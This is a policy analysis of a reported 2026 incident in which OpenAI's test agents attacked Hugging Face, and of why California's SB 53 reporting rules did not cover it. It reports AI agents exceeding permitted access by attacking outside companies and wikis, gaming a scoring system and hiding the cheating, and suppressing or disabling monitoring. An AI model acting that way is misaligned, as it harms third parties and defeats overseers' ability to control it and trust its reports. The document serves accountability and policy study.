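OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' connection to the attack on 21 July, one day after finding it. In its statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but OpenAI left out the warnings from May, June and early July. It first described the earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August. In its full technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

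Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers to the test and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that its models were after the answers.

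But the period they examined ended on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alert. The public still relies mainly on OpenAI to explain why it noticed so late. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents at every company, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents breaking out of tests, faking results or acting against their users' intentions.

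Google defended its public silence by saying that its model had caused no harm and had ended each intrusion after identifying the company as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies reward people for reporting weaknesses in their systems. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google also said it had told the three companies and federal authorities. Telling the victims matters most, since they have to change their passwords. But the bug bounty comparison is poor, because companies that offer bounties invite people to test them, and these three had not. Neither Google nor Irregular has named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't check that the model stopped when Google says it did. The case of Anthropic's research model is also a reason not to read much into a model stopping once.

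In the policy memo *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien write that what policymakers and the public learn about the case depends on voluntary disclosure, because it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. Hugging Face's decision to publish was also voluntary. A victim worried about its reputation might have repaired its servers and said nothing, leaving OpenAI with less evidence to compare with its own.

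Outsiders have kept finding more incidents. According to Willison's log, independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another public code library, in May. Most of the same researchers had already found that OpenAI agents were exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Their report prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own sites, and in October it announced that it had found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents there too. The edits appear to have begun on 12 May, nearly five months earlier.

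## California's SB 53 and the incidents it did not cover

California was the first American state to make developers of the most capable AI models report dangerous incidents. Its law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), had been in force for about six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state office that receives the reports said OpenAI did not have to file one for the break-in.

### What the law requires

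SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

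- publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

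A report can be very short. The state's form must cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name the companies.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

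The law also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only maintained the software service that OpenAI's agents crashed in July might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it helps less if the incident broke no rule.

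### Why the intrusion "did not meet the threshold"

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. A critical safety incident must fit one of four categories, three of which require actual harm.

| Category | Key words | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered model | Access to "the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury" | No known theft of weights and no injuries |
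| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Far below the required scale |
| Loss of control | "Causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no injuries |
| Deception | "Uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but they caused far less harm than the definition requires.

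The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm to anyone. It requires that the model used deception to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer, that it did so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and that this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered each condition and doubted that the intrusion met all three.

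Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. OpenAI later found that the agents had tried to hide their cheating, which strengthens the case for deception, but Snow testified before the company published that finding.

Lawyers can also disagree about the evaluation exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a specific task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading seems closer to the exception's wording, in which "this behavior" refers to the deception.

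The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena think an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries fell far short of the disasters the law describes. Someone could reply that agents able to break into an AI company might also be able to break into a hospital. But the developer initially decides which interpretation applies, and it has an obvious reason to choose the less alarming one. The developer may also need a long investigation to find out whether a model was deceptive, although an incident report is meant to alert the government to something that needs investigating.

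Even if SB 53 had applied, the state would not have learned of OpenAI's incident any sooner. OpenAI learned that it was responsible on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after its public statement. The deadline would matter more for a company that preferred to stay silent, as Google did until September. A confidential report from Google in August would have informed the state, though not the public.

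The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and the law sets no minimum standard for how hard a developer must look for one. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

### Companies write their own safety rules

SB 53 lets companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published.

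A dispute over this duty began in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

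OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the safety report for the new model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it said it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project objected that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

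OpenAI may have been right about the model, but it had written the rule, interpreted it when the model came out, and chosen the tests that showed the rule didn't apply. Taxpayers who look for loopholes have to work with rules that somebody else wrote. A court could still reject OpenAI's interpretation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar excuse for failing to follow a framework. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

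A company can also change its promises. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain dangers. The usual argument against one company pausing alone is that less careful rivals would carry on and take the lead. This is a serious argument, but it applies to most safety measures that are expensive or slow a company down.

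If a large developer makes a material change to its SB 53 framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally drop a promise by removing it from the framework and explaining why, although ignoring a promise that is still in the framework breaks the law. Publication lets critics object to the change, and it may embarrass a company that weakens its rules just before releasing a risky model.

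There is a reasonable case for letting companies write the first version of their safety precautions. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective methods, while waiting could leave people exposed. Companies have much of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can use to write better laws. This approach depends on officials being able to check the evidence, but SB 53 does not require an independent audit.

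### Would other laws have caught it?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that both define the term exactly as California does, so all three laws leave out the same incidents. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition.

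| Law | Position in July 2026 | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not in force until January 2027 | Probably not, because the definition is the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not in force until 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty not yet enforced | Possibly |

Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. An auditor who read OpenAI's records might have questioned the decision to restart the hacking tests in July. But an annual audit could easily come months after the intrusion, and it checks whether the company followed a framework that the company itself wrote.

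The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum. Even this law might not have applied, because OpenAI could have argued that access to five datasets and some stolen credentials was not serious harm. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. With such an agreement, American officials could learn about an American company's incident from European authorities.

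### Can a court punish an agent's break-in?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would probably have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. It generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack test machines, and there is no sign that anyone intended them to attack Hugging Face. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

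Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see a possible way around this in a provision of the law that punishes recklessly causing damage. Running a capable hacking model with its safeguards switched off and some connection to the outside world could count as reckless. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. A prosecutor would have to attribute the agents' intentions to the company, or show that somebody there knew such an attack was practically certain.

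Two earlier cases are of limited help. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim that a carmaker's remote software update had unintentionally caused damage. But Morris released his program onto a network and Porsche deliberately sent its update, whereas OpenAI had tried, though badly, to keep its agents off the internet.

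Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can help defend against a charge of recklessness. This advice could make testing safer if it leads people to think before they weaken a safeguard. It could also produce records that mainly protect the company, like the minutes in which tax avoiders recorded business purposes.

A victim could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused damage as a result. The warnings OpenAI received in May, June and early July would be important evidence. A court might also consider the legislature's statement in SB 53 that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under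 other laws.

A developer sued for negligence could argue that its rivals had made similar mistakes, and several had. This is not a complete defence, because courts can find that a whole industry was careless. A bigger limitation is that negligence law often gives little or no compensation for purely financial loss, which might be most of the harm an intrusion causes. A victim also has to know about the intrusion, and two of the companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

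Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance. The suit concerns ChatGPT's risks to its users, according to National Law Review (2026), so it won't settle what a developer owes to strangers whose computers its agents attack.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 16 November 2026, about four months after it happened. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its unsafe testing endangered anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

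OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than published material and redacted messages.

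OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company also denies stonewalling and says it has found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

The fines may turn out to be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

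80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A judge could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, and could make OpenAI give up profits. The state is also asking for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, expects the case to have another benefit, because the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of the intrusion. A settlement could prevent that.

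The lawsuit was still at an early stage at the start of December, and no court had ruled on the allegations. No criminal charges or settlements over the intrusion had been reported. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the whole industry, and attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI for information, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

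### Repairs and proposals

Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks on 3 August. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after the governor signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Requiring monitoring would be an improvement, because a company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. But the definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better than the UK test two weeks later, when an agent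 tried to slip malicious code into a public project. That code might eventually have exposed somebody's secrets, but the attempt itself involved no confidential information.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | California hearing on the intrusion | No |
| 21 August | OpenAI proposes amendments | No |
| 4 September | Authors of the three state laws call for an industry safety pact | No |
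| 29 September | AI company leaders sign safety standards at the White House | No, they are voluntary |
| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI must answer |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Only if a court issues an order |
| 30 November | UK proposes a "Manchester Compact" | No |

OpenAI made its request near the end of California's legislative session. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed to ensure, among other things, adequate reporting of serious incidents.

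KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that three legislators who had just passed the country's first AI safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, want developers to negotiate a common pace of development and let third parties verify it. They turned to the companies because, they say, AI advances are "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". A pact would depend on the developers that most want to race agreeing to join it.

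Federal law could replace all these state rules. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national standards that include a way to pause development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligent AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. None of these proposals is binding on developers yet.

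### Is the law learning or always one incident behind?

The hopeful view is that the agents alerted California to a gap in its law while causing limited damage. Within weeks, legislators were discussing the gap and the company responsible was asking them to close it. The attorney general could already use broad laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance without waiting for an amendment. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

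SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This annual review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed to cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The legislature can still change that definition, but it has to act on its own initiative and persuade the governor.

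Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it understood what they were doing. An auditor might have improved the monitoring beforehand. Critics in 2024 called the dangers hypothetical, an argument that weakened only after a real attack.

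If each fix to the law covers only the latest incident, developers will keep having incidents that the law doesn't cover. Bonta's complaint gives an example of what the next one might be. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts Bonta's point that OpenAI had reported finding internal agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that did this during ordinary work would fall outside the evaluation exception, but its developer could still argue that the agent hadn't used deception or increased the risk of a catastrophe.

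Arnold and Llerena suggest deciding what developers must report by how much the government would learn from it. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous new abilities and security failures, even if nobody had been hurt. An agency with limited power to revise the list could respond to a new kind of incident without waiting for the legislature. This approach would probably work better than another list of past events. It would also bring in many minor reports, so the agency would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

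A wider reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion only when it went back to its records. A company that searched less carefully would have less to report and might appear safer. Minimum monitoring standards and outside audits would reduce that advantage, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so they are not punished for finding problems.

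For now, California depends heavily on investigations that start after an incident becomes public. Bonta announced his investigation in September, nearly two months after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the intrusion themselves. OpenAI then told his office about the 80 losses of control.
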